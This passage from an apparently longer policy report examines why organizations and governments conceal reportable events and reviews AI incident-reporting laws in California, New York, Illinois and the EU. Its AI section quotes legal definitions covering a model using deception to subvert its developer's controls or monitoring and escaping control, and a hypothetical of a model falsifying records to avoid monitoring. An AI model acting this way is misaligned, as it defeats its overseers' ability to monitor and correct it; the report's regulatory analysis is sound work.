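If a country rejects an amendment, the earlier text still applies to it. It is legally somewhat unclear what would happen if the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, a level these countries have not accepted. Rejection matters less for notification. The amended chart specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, such as the one in the mining town, but the older version already covered events of unknown cause. An official using either version would answer the same four questions, and the country would still have to notify if two answers were yes.

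## Why are reportable events concealed, and how are they found out?

Some reports never arrive because nobody noticed the event or had time to report it. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, and half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on outbreak reporting. No other barrier scored as high. Fear of economic loss and damaged reputations also held reports back. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that governments were sometimes late because they were unwilling to report. This is strategic underreporting, which means withholding, delaying or downgrading a report because it would harm whoever makes it. Extra staff and clearer definitions do little to prevent it.

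### The choice between reporting and silence

Suppose a company has had a reportable event and cares only about its own costs. Reporting the event would cost it *C* in lost share value, lawsuits and management time. If it stays silent, it will lose *D* if outsiders find out, which has probability *q*. Its expected loss from silence is *qD*, so it does better by staying silent when *q* is less than *C*/*D*.

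Suppose reporting an event would cost a company $10 million and being caught concealing it would cost $40 million. Concealment is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, it costs an average of $4 million, $6 million less than reporting. A regulator can change the company's decision by making discovery more likely or more expensive, or by making reporting cheaper.

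Reporting an outbreak can also bring a country help. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) model a government deciding whether to report. If it does, other countries impose trade and travel restrictions, while the WHO sends medical assistance. The government reports if the restrictions would cost the country less than the assistance is worth. The value of the assistance is how much it reduces the probability of an epidemic, multiplied by what an epidemic would cost the country.

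Suppose an epidemic would cost $10 billion, and assistance would cut its probability from 20 to 12 per cent. The assistance is worth 0.08 × $10 billion, or $800 million. The government will report if it expects restrictions to cost $500 million, but not if it expects them to cost $1 billion. If half the cost of an epidemic is lost lives and the government is indifferent to them, the assistance is worth only $400 million to it, and it will not report in either case.

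In the model, a government also decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks before it decides whether to report one. A government that would not report an outbreak has less reason to pay for the tests that would find it. Laxminarayan and Malani conclude that outside money for surveillance mostly replaces what the country would have spent. If the money depends on reporting, the country has a further reason to cut its own surveillance. Tests that produce false alarms also discourage reporting, because a country that reports a false alarm suffers the restrictions and receives medical help it doesn't need.

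### When silence gives the secret away

Outsiders can also draw conclusions from silence. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Smith gives the example of students who can choose whether to disclose their grades. Suppose their grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would do better to disclose. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose as well. This continues until everyone has disclosed except perhaps the very worst student, who gains nothing by it.

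The economists Robert Verrecchia and Ronald Dye each found a reason why this process can stop early. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a cost. Suppose disclosing grades costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. A student with a 2.6 then gains nothing by disclosing, because employers already assume that silent students average 2.3. Everyone below 2.6 stays silent. If the cost doubles, the cut-off rises to 3.2.

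Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when disclosing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One of his explanations is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any news. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, but one student in five has no grades to show and cannot prove it. Employers cannot assume that a student who shows no grades has bad ones, so students with averages below about 2.6 can withhold theirs and pass for students who have none. If half the students have no grades, the cut-off rises to about 2.8.

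*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) complicates the prediction by showing that a cost of disclosure does not always lead to silence. If disasters are common enough, investors may fear the worst from a silent company, and even companies with bad news will prefer to publish it. Many of the managers' earnings forecasts in the paper's sample contained bad news, which the simpler models cannot explain. The paper attributes this to disclosure costs that differ between companies and that investors can't observe.

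These models suggest that regular reports are easier to enforce than reports of unexpected events. Investors know that a listed company has quarterly results, so they will notice and suspect the worst if it doesn't publish them. But when a company says nothing about cyber-attacks, it may not have had any.

### Cyber-attacks that companies withheld

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, tested whether companies hide their worst attacks. They collected 276 attacks on 156 US listed companies between 2010 and 2015, long before Item 1.05 of Form 8-K existed. They classed an attack as withheld if the company knew about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. In a further 86 cases, the company called the attack immaterial or ignored reports of it.

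| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Average change in share price over about a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average number of analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

After adjusting for movements in the wider market, the fall in share price can be distinguished from chance for withheld attacks but not for disclosed ones. Companies followed by fewer analysts withheld attacks more often, which would make sense if analysts help to uncover them.

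Amir and colleagues used these figures to estimate when managers disclose. In Dye's model, investors discount a silent company's shares by the probability that it is hiding an attack times the average damage from hidden attacks. Managers disclose an attack if doing so would cost less than this discount. Dividing the largest loss managers will disclose by the average loss from hidden attacks therefore gives the probability that investors must assign to a hidden attack for disclosure to be worthwhile.

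The largest loss is hard to observe, so the researchers assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the maximum. The maximum is then twice the average, or 1.44 per cent. Dividing that by 3.56 per cent gives about 40 per cent, which is how likely investors must think an attack is before managers disclose it. Without the assumption, the figure could be as low as 20 per cent. Both figures are rough because they depend on the small average fall after disclosed attacks.

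As an illustration from the same data, if reporting an attack costs 0.72 per cent of the company's value and being found out costs 3.56 per cent, the company loses less on average by staying silent when the chance of discovery is below about 20 per cent (0.72/3.56). But this calculation treats the two groups of attacks as alike. The withheld attacks were worse, so disclosing them immediately would probably have cost more than 0.72 per cent.

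Some companies later published estimates of the damage, which averaged 1.8 per cent of company value for withheld attacks and 0.6 per cent for disclosed ones. If reporting a severe attack would have cost the full 1.8 per cent, the break-even chance rises to about 51 per cent. Only 13 withheld attacks had such an estimate, so this figure is uncertain too.

Amir and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of withholding from the severity of the attack. Some US states require companies to notify the state's attorney general of certain data breaches. Companies incorporated in those states withheld 11.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 19.0 per cent elsewhere. Using this difference, the researchers found no clear sign that withholding itself lowered share prices. If that is right, a company loses no more by being found out than by reporting, so it gains by withholding unless discovery is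 certain. The test is weak because it depends on a small difference between states, but it suggests that the 20 per cent threshold may be far too low.

The study could not include attacks that nobody outside the company ever discovered. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers note that companies usually defend their silence by calling the attack immaterial. The researchers think the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosure.

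Managers can also profit personally from silence. In a 2019 study of 192 attacks, which the same researchers described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, top officers sold shares after attacks that their companies withheld and before investors learned of them, but other insiders did not. The researchers found no significant insider selling before attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily.

Managers were less likely to withhold news of an attack and trade on it where state law clearly required notice than where the decision depended more on their own discretion. This is a correlation, and companies in stricter states may differ in other ways. Still, it is a good reason not to leave a reporting threshold entirely to the people who could gain from silence.

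### What honesty costs a country

When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food products. According to Laxminarayan and Malani, the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic itself cost in health care and lost work.

China delayed reporting SARS. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* dates the start of the outbreak to 16 November 2002. The health ministry reported it to the WHO 87 days later, on 11 February 2003, giving a count of 300 cases and 5 deaths. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong province stayed one night at a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people. SARS eventually spread to 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people.

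Even after its first report, China did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until early April. It was not clearly breaking the IHR, which did not yet cover new diseases. But silence did not protect its economy. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during the outbreak and that SARS cost the world economy an estimated $40 billion. Staying silent may have seemed better in November, when officials could still hope that the outbreak would fade before anyone abroad noticed.

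South Africa reported much faster in 2021 and suffered for it. It notified the WHO of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November, less than three weeks after the earliest sample later found to contain it. Some countries restricted travel from southern Africa less than a day after South Africa confirmed the variant, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021). The government complained that this was "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added in a foreign ministry statement, *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (DIRCO, 2021), that other countries had found new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa without facing the same reaction.

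The United Kingdom was the first country to ban flights from the region. By the time it lifted the ban on 15 December, Omicron was already dominant in Britain, according to *Omicron*, a review of the discovery and the response. The ban may still have slowed the spread for a few days or weeks. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* concludes that such restrictions can benefit public health, but warns that they may also make countries reluctant to share discoveries.

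*The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa* found that some African countries were unwilling to share genetic data promptly because they feared travel bans. A country that closes its border may gain a little time against one variant, but it also makes other countries less likely to report the next one. The International Health Regulations (IHR) do little to prevent such closures. A country that imposes strict travel measures must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider, but the country faces no penalty if it refuses.

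### Radiation detectors abroad

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected abnormal radiation. They first suspected a leak at their own plant but ruled it out. The wind direction suggested that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union, and Swedish officials demanded an explanation.

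Moscow admitted the accident that evening. It continued to play down the danger, according to the blog The Option Space, and did not disclose the full extent of the damage until a meeting with the IAEA on 25 August.

The release was so large that discovery was almost certain, and the Soviet government could only delay it by staying silent. Officials evidently do not always weigh consequences as calmly as they do in the reporting model, and some may fear their own superiors more than foreign governments.

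The Swedish detectors picked up Chernobyl's fallout because it crossed a border. They would not have revealed a core melt from which almost nothing escaped, as at Three Mile Island, or a set of broken emergency generators. Foreign monitoring therefore makes it hard to hide the accidents covered by the Early Notification Convention, but it does little to expose precursors. Even at Chernobyl, it revealed that radiation had escaped, but the Soviet Union still held the data on the reactor.

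### Rumours and the WHO

Outbreaks leave other traces, such as messages between doctors, local news stories and sick travellers. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the WHO questioned China about SARS in early 2003 because of phone and internet messages in Guangdong and posts on ProMED-mail, a private service that shares reports of outbreaks.

The 2005 revision of the IHR turned this practice into a procedure, so a government can no longer keep an event out of the system simply by not notifying the WHO. Under Article 9, the WHO may use reports from sources other than the government concerned, including the media and private individuals. It must assess these reports and ask the government for verification before acting on them. Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to send a first reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information it has. If the government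 then refuses an offer to work together and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

The WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The same day, the WHO's system for scanning public sources picked up a ProMED post about the outbreak. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China for information, and it asked again the next day. On 3 January China replied that there were 44 pneumonia cases of unknown cause.

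The outside sources quickly revealed the outbreak, but they could not show its size or how it spread. The WHO depended on the Chinese authorities for that information, and they did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome in the first days of January, but the sequence was not made public until the 11th. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned colleagues about the disease. Talwar and colleagues conclude that local delays in reporting the outbreak's existence and extent set back the global response by several weeks.

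Unofficial reporting works best where people can speak freely. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared the dates of ProMED and WHO reports. It found that the gap between them was related to a country's civil liberties, and that adoption of the 2005 regulations was associated with a smaller gap.

Rumours can make a government more willing to report officially. In the earlier example, a government stayed silent because it expected restrictions to cost $1 billion, more than the $800 million that assistance was worth. If other countries would impose $400 million of restrictions on suspicion alone, a report adds only $600 million to the cost, which is less than the assistance is worth, so the government will send it.

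Laxminarayan and Malani argue that false rumours of outbreaks may be "a blessing in disguise". They suggest that the WHO could offer to audit countries' negative test results. Falsely suspected countries would want to let inspectors in, and those that refused would look more suspicious. The audits are a good idea, but the false rumours are harder to defend, because a poor country could lose months of trade before anyone cleared it, and people might start to ignore warnings from a service that was often wrong.

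### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Some events leave no trace that outsiders can detect. In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for General Electric, wrote to the Japanese authorities. He said the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had concealed damage he had found in a steam dryer in 1989.

The nuclear regulator NISA, which took over the case when it was founded in 2001, let TEPCO investigate itself and gave the company Sugaoka's name. On 29 August 2002 NISA announced 29 suspected cases of false records at three TEPCO plants, some concerning cracks in the steel shrouds around reactor cores. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

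One letter exposed records that official inspectors had failed to question. But it arrived 11 years after the 1989 inspection, and the authorities took another two years to act on it publicly. NISA also gave TEPCO the informant's name, which gave other employees a reason to keep quiet. A reporting system that depends on whistleblowers therefore has to protect them from the organizations they report on.

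The NRC has long kept resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, usually two or more at each site. They can go almost anywhere without notice, read the plant's internal records and talk to its staff. This makes events harder to hide, and the inspectors can notice problems the operator has not recognized.

Inspectors based at a nuclear plant can miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The damage had developed over several years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were based at the plant. The operator, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. It paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine and another $28 million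 to settle a criminal case.

Inspectors cannot examine everything, so they also rely on what the operator tells them. They make concealed events more likely to be found, but they do not replace a duty to report or a penalty for lying.

The three regimes give outsiders very different powers.

| | US listed companies | US nuclear plants | Outbreaks under the IHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Outside auditors check the accounts; the regulator has no resident staff | Resident inspectors work at the plant | WHO teams need the government's consent |
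| Whistleblowers | Legal protection, and a share of large fines | Legal protection | The WHO may keep a source confidential where this is justified |
| Penalties for silence | Fines and investor lawsuits | Fines, loss of the licence and prosecution for deliberate violations | None |

In finance, a whistleblower whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the authorities collect. This can make up for a lost career, and it also means that managers who hide an event must trust everyone who knows about it to stay silent.

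### Fines and the SolarWinds hack

Hackers linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into software made by SolarWinds, and thousands of organizations installed it. Four companies that had used the software misled investors about how the hack had affected them, and the SEC fined them in October 2024.

| Company | Fine | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions |
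| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described the intrusion and its risks only in general terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It left out what kind of code the attackers had taken and how many encrypted passwords they had accessed |

These fines came almost four years after the hack became public and were small compared with possible stock market losses. For a company worth $10 billion, the average fall in market value that Amir and colleagues found after a withheld attack would be $356 million. A fine of a few million dollars adds little to that loss, though it may matter more to an executive whose name appears in the case. The SEC's two Republican commissioners objected to the fines, partly because they thought some of the missing details would not have mattered to investors.

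The SEC sued SolarWinds itself and the company's head of security in 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security before the hack and then about the hack. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims. He rejected the claim about the company's first Form 8-K on the attack, filed within days, because he found that the SEC was relying on hindsight. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case.

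The judge was right to allow for what a company can know in the first few days. If companies could be punished for every detail missing from a quick report, they would have a reason to wait. But the dismissal may have persuaded some companies that the SEC is unlikely to pursue them, particularly now that it is trying to reduce disclosure generally.

### Protecting reporters or punishing silence

The effect of a fine depends on what it punishes. The company in the earlier example would lose $10 million by reporting and $40 million by being found out. A regulator could add a $20 million fine in several ways.

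| Fine | Cost of reporting | Cost of being found out | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |
| $20 million for the event, reported or not | $30 million | $60 million | 50% |
| $20 million only for silence | $10 million | $60 million | 17% |
| $20 million if found out, $5 million if reported | $15 million | $60 million | 25% |

A fine for the event doubles the break-even chance, whereas a fine for silence lowers it. But if a company that reports pays nothing for a careless accident, it has less reason to prevent the next one. The last row is a compromise in which the company still pays something for the event but is no more inclined to hide it than if there were no fine.

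Laxminarayan and Malani cite a similar argument from criminal law by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who favoured lower penalties for companies that report their employees' crimes. But regulators control only part of what a company loses by reporting. They can reduce its fine, but they cannot make its customers stay or stop investors from selling.

Punishment is less useful against governments. In the model, the WHO can prove that a country hid an outbreak only after the outbreak has become an epidemic. By then the country has suffered so much that a further penalty adds little. Other countries would also have to enforce the penalty, and they might be reluctant to punish a large trading partner.

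There is better evidence for rewards. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports of meningitis from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak during the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated and scrutinized those from countries with the disease more closely. A country that reported cases could thus cause trouble for its pilgrims. From 1996 a new international programme gave subsidized vaccine to countries that could show they had an outbreak.

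Reporting changed as these incentives would suggest. Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting meningitis fell by a further 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi requirement, and rose by about 6 points a year under the vaccine programme. Measles reporting by the same countries did not change in similar ways. Countries outside the region where meningitis epidemics are common could more plausibly claim to have no cases, and the fall was largest among them.

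The study was observational, so other causes are possible. The WHO introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis at about the same time as the vaccine programme. The earlier fall is also less certain when the researchers compare it with measles. However, the new method should have increased reporting most in the countries with the most meningitis, and reporting rose more sharply in countries with less.

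In the vaccine programme, the reward for reporting also helped to control the danger, which is true of few reporting systems. Where no such reward exists, a regulator can at least avoid adding to the disadvantages of honest reporting by accepting incomplete first reports, letting reporters correct them without penalty, and keeping sensitive details confidential while people are still dealing with the event. Heavy penalties are easier to justify for false records and deliberate silence, but they will deter people only if inspectors, whistleblowers or outside monitors have a realistic chance of discovering the concealment.

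## What must AI developers report today?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain events, but two of the state laws have not taken effect yet. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

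The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when it trains a very large model and, separately, to report serious incidents involving such a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU notice of a large model | EU incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | A model passes the training threshold, or will pass it | Serious incident |
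| Threshold | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Same as California | Same as California | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can step in | The developer |
| Clock start | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Passing the threshold, or learning that the model will | Becoming aware |
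| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two weeks | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same as for the notice |

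The state laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states use the same definition, which has four parts. The wording below comes from the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

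- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

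A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Securities law takes nearly the opposite approach, treating harm to outsiders as material only if it matters to investors.

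The first three parts of the definition apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has caused damage. If a thief copies the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until the theft leads to an injury. A nuclear operator, by contrast, must report a broken containment even if the reactor is running normally.

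Only the fourth part covers precursors, and it is a judgement trigger, because the developer must decide whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. The exception for tests is understandable, because without it the developers that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. But the exception excludes much of the early evidence, because developers often find deception in tests before it appears anywhere else.

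No part of the definition of an incident covers a capability, so a developer has no incident to report if a test shows that a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. California's legislature wanted more than this. Its findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and New York's findings contain nearly the same words.

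### Three days or fifteen

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, gives 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses only the reasonable-belief trigger.

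Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers learn from logs that a model has been falsifying its records to avoid monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. After nine days of review, the company's lawyers conclude at 09:00 on Wednesday 10 March that this was a critical safety incident.

In Illinois the report was due by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March, since the logs alone support a reasonable belief. In New York the company might argue that it could wait until 13 March, 72 hours after its determination, because the law does not specify which deadline takes priority. A regulator would probably reject this argument, since it would make the reasonable-belief deadline pointless. California's SB 53 does not define discovery, so the report there is due on 16 March if the company discovered the incident on 1 March, or on 25 March if discovery means the lawyers'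 conclusion.

The Illinois rule's reasonable-belief standard improves on Item 1.05 of Form 8-K because a slow legal review does not delay the reporting deadline. Under Item 1.05, the reporting period starts only once the company has decided that a cyber-attack is material.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. The ordinary report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and the developer can amend it later. All three states also ask whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports too.

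The reports are exempt from public-records laws, although agencies can pass them to other parts of government. California must publish anonymized totals every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Secrecy makes reporting less damaging for a developer, because customers and investors need not find out. It also means outsiders cannot yet tell whether developers have filed any reports in California or ignored the law.

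The fines do little to discourage silence. In the earlier example of a company that would lose $10 million by reporting an event and $40 million by being found out, silence was cheaper if the chance of discovery was below 25 per cent. Adding a $1 million fine lowers that threshold only to 24 per cent (10/41). New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. A $10 million fine would have lowered the threshold to 20 per cent.

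### What states learn about dangerous models

Developers must disclose some capability findings, but on a schedule or when they release a model. When a large developer releases a frontier model in California, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Giving the model to its own staff or to outside testers does not count as a release.

California and New York require a large developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of its models. The summary is due every three months by default. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

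This is the best source of information the states have on unreleased models. But if a developer sends its summary on 31 March and discovers a dangerous capability on 1 April, the state may not learn of it until the end of June on the default schedule. Even then, the developer could leave it out, because the duty covers risks from *internal use* and the developer could reason that a model's skill with pathogens is dangerous only in the hands of outsiders.

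The states also leave the choice of tests largely to the developers. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their employer to the attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

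The employee does not have to show that an incident has occurred. A member of the safety team could therefore tell California's attorney general about a dangerous capability that the company had no duty to report as an incident. An engineer on another team has less protection. Other state law protects her if she reports a violation, but a dangerous capability may not count as a violation.

RAISE has no whistleblower section, and neither California nor Illinois offers a financial reward like the SEC's. But in California, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to retaliation such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

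Illinois also requires independent audits, and its AI law is the first in a US state to do so. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor each year who has no financial interest in the company. The auditor checks the developer's published safety framework, release reports and summaries on internal use, and can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents within 72 hours, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents.

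### Europe's two duties

The EU's duty to report incidents resembles the American ones. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on a related rule. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. They have up to 15 days in other cases.

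The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm is enough to start it, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for disruptions of infrastructure. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has clarified that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is close to the nuclear approach of reporting an incident before explaining it.

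The other duty, under Article 52, applies even if no harm has occurred. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The condition is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. A grace period on enforcement ended a year later, according to the compliance site GPAI Safeguards.

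This is the nearest thing in law to a capability trigger. It applies before anyone is hurt, and often before the model exists. Developers can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of deciding to train it. The three state laws would not cover the model unless further training added 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

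### How loosely compute tracks capability

The EU uses training compute as a proxy for capability but allows for errors in both directions. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer argue that its model does not present systemic risk despite passing the compute threshold. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

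It needs that flexibility because better training methods could reduce the computation required for the same abilities. If they halved it twice, the model in the example would need only 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its developer would have no automatic duty to notify anyone, although the model would be just as dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged the same problem when it wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks. A state department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition.

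A model can also become more capable without further training, when someone connects it to better tools or finds a better way to prompt it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Two models trained with the same amount of computation may also differ greatly in their skill at hacking or virology, and a threshold that all the leading models pass cannot identify which of them are dangerous. The notice is still useful as a first filter, and the Code adds some of the missing detail by requiring signatories to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market.

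### Federal and Chinese rules

The US federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws without creating a federal equivalent. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A December 2025 White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reported.

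Around May 2026, Trump cancelled a plan for the government to vet frontier models, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still calling for federal regulation. All three states have a procedure for letting developers meet a suitable federal standard, if one appears, instead of the state's own reporting rule.

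China's rules concern what a model produces. Under measures from 2023, providers of generative AI must promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. A second set of rules from the same year covers synthetic media such as deepfakes and requires "timely" reports to the internet regulator. These duties give the state a channel for incident reports from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the trigger is illegal content. A developer would not have to report that its model had learned to find software flaws.

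### What developers have promised

Some developers have promised to tell governments about dangerous capabilities whether or not a law requires it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) lists these promises.

Anthropic made the clearest commitment, promising to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the second of its safety levels. This is a capability trigger, because the level of protection depends on what the model can do, but the commitment has no deadline or named agency.

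Google DeepMind's commitment was weaker. If a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company would "aim to" share information with the authorities where this would help. The commitment did not cover a model with the same capability if Google judged its own safeguards sufficient.

The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's 2026 framework commits it to consider, after an incident, whether any outreach beyond its legal duties is "advisable", but leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also agreed to share information on "capabilities of concern" with one another. It is unclear how they use this agreement, and it does not replace reporting to a government.

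SB 53 can make a promise of this kind binding. Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish under the law, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. But a developer can avoid being bound by not making the promise, by making it in a separate document, or by removing it from the framework and publishing the change with a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI's framework also shows that developers can describe dangerous capabilities in enough detail for a notification rule. It sorts models into three tiers for several kinds of risk.

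| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
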